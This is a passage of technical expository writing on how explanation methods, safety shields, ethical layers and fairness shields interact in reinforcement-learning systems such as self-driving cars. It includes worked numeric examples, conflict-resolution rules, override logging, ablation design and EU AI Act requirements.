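The explanation that Nagendran and colleagues tested could also hide the problem. If the groups differ in kidney function, for example, a patient from group b may have kidney function far from the state's average, so the explanation would probably not list it among its five features. Dividing the state by kidney function would let the policy recommend a different dose for each group, if the records contain enough patients to estimate both.

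## Combining explanation, safety, ethics and fairness in one system

In the sepsis experiments, a doctor decided whether to follow the AI's advice. A self-driving car must act before a person could review its decisions, so automatic layers have to check them. If the car has both an ethical layer and a safety shield, these can conflict with the policy and with each other. An explanation of one component may then not explain what the car did.

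### One decision through the layers

Suppose a car on a wet, narrow street approaches a pedestrian at the kerb while a van comes the other way. Swerving around the pedestrian has the highest action value, so the policy selects it as the candidate action. The shield permits actions with a collision risk of up to 0.02. The ethical layer gives each action a moral penalty between 0 and 1 for the risk it poses to people outside the car, and permits actions with a penalty of up to 0.2.

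| Action | Collision risk | Moral cost | Moral cost with a motorcyclist close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Keep speed | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swerve | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Braking carries slightly more collision risk than keeping speed because the car might skid. When nobody is behind the car, the shield allows braking or keeping speed, while the ethical layer allows braking or swerving. Braking is the only action both allow, so the car brakes.

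Suppose the policy uses attention and puts its largest weight on the pedestrian when it proposes to swerve. The van prevents the swerve, though it may have hardly any weight. The ethical layer rules out keeping speed because of the pedestrian, so the car brakes. An engineer who sees the pedestrian's weight next to a record of the braking will probably conclude that the car braked for the pedestrian, even though the policy used that weight in proposing to swerve.

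If the layers override only 1 per cent of the policy's proposals, an explanation of the policy still covers most of the driving. But overrides tend to happen in dangerous situations, which are the ones people investigate.

### Why the order of layers matters

In the example, each layer produces a set of permitted actions and the car chooses from the overlap, so the order of the layers doesn't matter. The order does matter if each layer replaces forbidden actions itself. For instance, the shield might replace them with the least risky action, which is keeping speed, while the ethical layer might replace them with the permitted action with the highest action value, which is swerving.

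Braking would satisfy both the ethical layer and the shield, but the car doesn't brake whichever layer runs first. If the ethical layer runs first, it allows the swerve, and the shield then replaces it with keeping speed, which the ethical layer forbids. If the shield runs first, it replaces the swerve with keeping speed, and the ethical layer changes that back to swerving, which the shield forbids.

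*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safety, fairness and accountability, proposes two ways for a shield to choose a replacement action. It can pick an action that leads to a state many steps away from an unsafe one, or to a state that stays safe even if observations arrive late. Neither criterion includes who bears the risk. Engineers could instead use the ethical layer to choose among the actions the shield permits.

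A system that chooses only actions permitted by both its safety shield and its ethical layer can still run out of options if engineers compute the two sets of permitted actions separately. Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle. The shield permits keeping speed because the car could still swerve at 10 metres, and the ethical layer permits it because the car could still brake at 10 metres. At 10 metres, however, the shield forbids braking because it is too late to stop, and the ethical layer forbids swerving because there is a cyclist in the next lane. The apparent moral dilemma comes from a design error, because computing both rules together would have required the car to brake at 20 metres.

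Some rules are also harder to enforce than others. *Towards Responsible AI* proves that if the rules only forbid certain states, the model is fully observed, and the rules can be kept at all, a shield can enforce them without ever overriding the agent unnecessarily. This guarantee doesn't hold for duties without a deadline. If an agent must call for help at least once, the shield has to force the call at some point, and it will then override an agent that would have called one step later.

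To guarantee its limit, a fairness shield must also be the last component that can change the action. If it makes the car yield and the safety shield then makes the car drive on, the fairness shield has to count the car as having driven on. Even with correct counts, it can't keep the gap between groups within the limit if the safety shield overrides it too often.

### When no action is left

Suppose a motorcyclist is following the car closely on the narrow street. Braking now puts the rider at risk, so its moral cost rises to 0.30 and the ethical layer permits only swerving. The shield still forbids swerving. Its own figures haven't changed, because its world model covers only the road ahead. Designers need a rule to settle the conflict, and the choice of rule determines the action:

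| Rule | Action |
|---|---|
| Lowest collision risk, with moral cost as a tie-breaker | keep speed |
| Lowest moral cost, with collision risk as a tie-breaker | swerve |
| Lowest moral cost among actions within the risk limit | brake |
| Lowest sum of collision risk and $w$ × moral cost | keep speed if $w$ < 0.01, brake if 0.01 < $w$ < 0.14, swerve if $w$ > 0.14 |
| Both limits must hold | none |

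Under strict priority, the car never sacrifices any of the more important aim for the less important one, but a tiny difference can determine its choice. It keeps its speed because that lowers collision risk by 0.002, which is probably less than the world model's error, even though braking has a much lower moral cost. Exact ties are rare, so an aim used only to break them has almost no influence. Setting a limit on collision risk instead of minimising it gives the other aim more influence, but the result then depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.011 instead of 0.02, the car would have to keep its speed.

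The name of a priority rule can also mislead. In this example, only the ethical layer accounts for the motorcyclist's safety, so "safety before ethics" is more controversial than it sounds.

A weighted sum always selects an action, but it doesn't guarantee that the action meets either limit. With a weight above 0.14, the car swerves at twice the permitted collision risk. The total also doesn't show how much each aim contributed. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends a separate reward for each aim when trade-offs between, for example, safety, fairness and efficiency must stay explicit. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, machine ethics researchers often use such rewards to include a moral dimension.

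*TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, contrasts two ways of training them. One produces a single policy, usually by combining the objectives into one number. The other produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, from which people can choose, as FAReL's users can choose a point on the Pareto front. A set makes trade-offs easier to explain, because engineers can show what the car would have done if safety had counted for more. With a single policy, they might have to train another one to show this.

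Constraints ensure that the car stays within both limits whenever some action allows it, and they make the conflict visible when none does. The car must still act in that case, so designers must decide which limit to relax. The car brakes if it keeps to the risk limit and exceeds the moral limit by as little as possible, and it swerves if it keeps to the moral limit. The designers' choice is a priority rule, which engineers may overlook because the car rarely uses it.

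### Explaining an override afterwards

A log of the proposed and final actions shows that an override happened, but to explain it, investigators also need each layer's rating of every available action, the limits and weights in force, the rule for settling conflicts and any random draws. The log should also record which sensor readings each component received and when. Otherwise investigators might mistake a shield's correct response to a half-second-old reading for an error.

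With a pre-shield, the policy never proposes a forbidden action, so the log needs an extra entry to record interventions. *Towards Responsible AI* counts an intervention whenever the policy would have chosen a forbidden action if all actions had been available. Engineers can log this by running the policy a second time without restrictions.

People may also want to know what would have happened without the override. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals. Engineers can test an intervention by switching off the shield in many similar scenes and counting the collisions. A counterfactual question is about one past event, such as whether this car would have hit this van if the shield had allowed the swerve. To answer that question, engineers need a causal model that keeps everything else about the event the same, including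 the van driver's reactions and the grip of the road. In a simulator they can replay the same random numbers, but on a real road they have to infer such hidden factors from the log.

In the example, the shield blocked a swerve with an estimated collision risk of 0.04. If the estimate is right, 96 out of 100 such swerves would end without a collision. The explanation that the shield blocked the swerve because the risk exceeded 0.02 is therefore accurate, but the claim that it prevented a collision is probably false.

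After an accident, investigators may ask whether the agent was steering towards the harm. *Towards Responsible AI* measures this with two quantities. Let $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities of the harm that any policy could have produced from that state, and $p$ the probability under the agent's own policy:

$$\text{agency}=p_{\max}-p_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient}=\frac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

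If the probability of hitting a pedestrian could have ranged from 0.01 to 0.81, a policy with a probability of 0.41 has an intention quotient of 0.5. If the shield and the ethical layer bring the probability down to 0.05, the quotient for the whole system is 0.05. Calculating both would show that the layers were compensating for a dangerous policy. When agency is close to zero, the quotient is not very informative, because the agent could hardly affect the outcome. The thesis demonstrates the method on a toy example and leaves open who should be held responsible.

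### A test of the trade-offs

To measure how much the components weaken one another, researchers would have to test them in every combination. Attention, robust training, an ethical layer, a safety shield and a fairness shield can each be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Training each combination ten times would take 320 runs. If the ethical layer and the shields act only at run time, researchers can train just the four combinations of attention and robust training, which takes 40 runs, and add the other layers afterwards. Layers that are active during training would need separate runs because they change what the policy learns.

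All the systems should face the same scenes and disturbances, and the disturbances should also affect the readings that the layers use. For each system, researchers would measure:

- return
- violations of the safety and moral limits
- the difference in outcomes between groups
- the faithfulness of explanations, using removal tests
- the stability of explanations

The removal tests should cover the car's final action as well as the policy's proposal. If the layers override a fifth of the proposals, a saliency map could pass every test on the proposals and still leave a fifth of the car's actions unexplained.

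Testing every combination matters because the layers' effects on return aren't always additive. Suppose the average return is 10 with no layers, 8 with either the shield or the ethical layer, and 5 with both. Each layer lowers the return by 2 points on its own, but by 3 when added to the other. The interaction is $5-8-8+10=-1$, perhaps because the two layers sometimes leave the car without a permitted action and it has to stop. An ablation that removes one layer at a time from the full system would attribute a loss of 3 points to each layer, or 6 in total, although the two layers together lower the return by only 5.

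Such a test could show what the system loses by including these particular components. To show that the aims themselves conflict, researchers would also have to vary the strength of each component, tune every system equally well and look for better designs. On small problems, they could compare the results with the best possible policy, as Vos and Verwer did for decision trees.

The fairness experiments in *Towards Responsible AI* resemble part of this design. They compare five ways of training a classifier, four of which penalise unfairness, each with and without a fairness shield. On income data grouped by gender, ordinary training produced a demographic-parity gap of 16 percentage points and an equal-opportunity gap of 9.6. A penalty on unequal acceptance rates cut the demographic-parity gap to 0.2 points and lowered accuracy only from 85 to 83 per cent, but it raised the equal-opportunity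 gap to 33 points, which researchers measuring only demographic parity would have missed.

In the thesis's experiments, the shield reduced accuracy less, on average, when the classifier's training penalised unfairness, but not in every case. On reoffending data grouped by race, with an equal-opportunity limit of 0.15, the shield reduced accuracy by 16.8 per cent after ordinary training, 14.3 per cent after training with a penalty on unequal acceptance rates, and 18.2 per cent after training with another fairness penalty. The experiments did not test explanations or disturbed inputs.

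Other studies cover different parts of the design. Shefin and colleagues combined three kinds of explanation with three protection methods and measured faithfulness with and without attacks, but left out fairness. Hinkenhuis and colleagues measured accuracy, bias and the consistency of explanations, but had no safety layer. Li and Okhrin varied the moral cost and removed components one at a time, but did not test explanations.

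### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission lists data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness among the requirements. Users must be able to interpret a system's output, and the people who oversee it must be able to override or stop it. The system must also cope with errors and faults and log events automatically. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of faithfulness.

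Training data must be sufficiently representative and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned to limit bias, as the law firm CMS explains. Providers must also look for and correct biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. Checking for these biases can require sensitive data, such as disability data to test how a system treats wheelchair users. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, allows more providers and users of AI systems to process such data, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

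The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
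| Systems in products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with their own safety laws, so the later date would probably apply to a high-risk sepsis dosing system that counts as a medical device.

Cars and aircraft come under Section B of the same annex. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI systems in these products. The articles on transparency, human oversight and robustness can affect self-driving cars and automated taxiing only through future rules under vehicle and aviation law.

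Where the requirements do apply, they can conflict. A doctor who can override a dosing shield can correct its mistakes but can also defeat its protection. Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance in meeting them. It does not rank the requirements, so providers have to choose their own rule for settling conflicts. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit a requirement where product law already provides equivalent protection. This reduces duplication but doesn't establish whether the doctor's decision or the shield's should take precedence.
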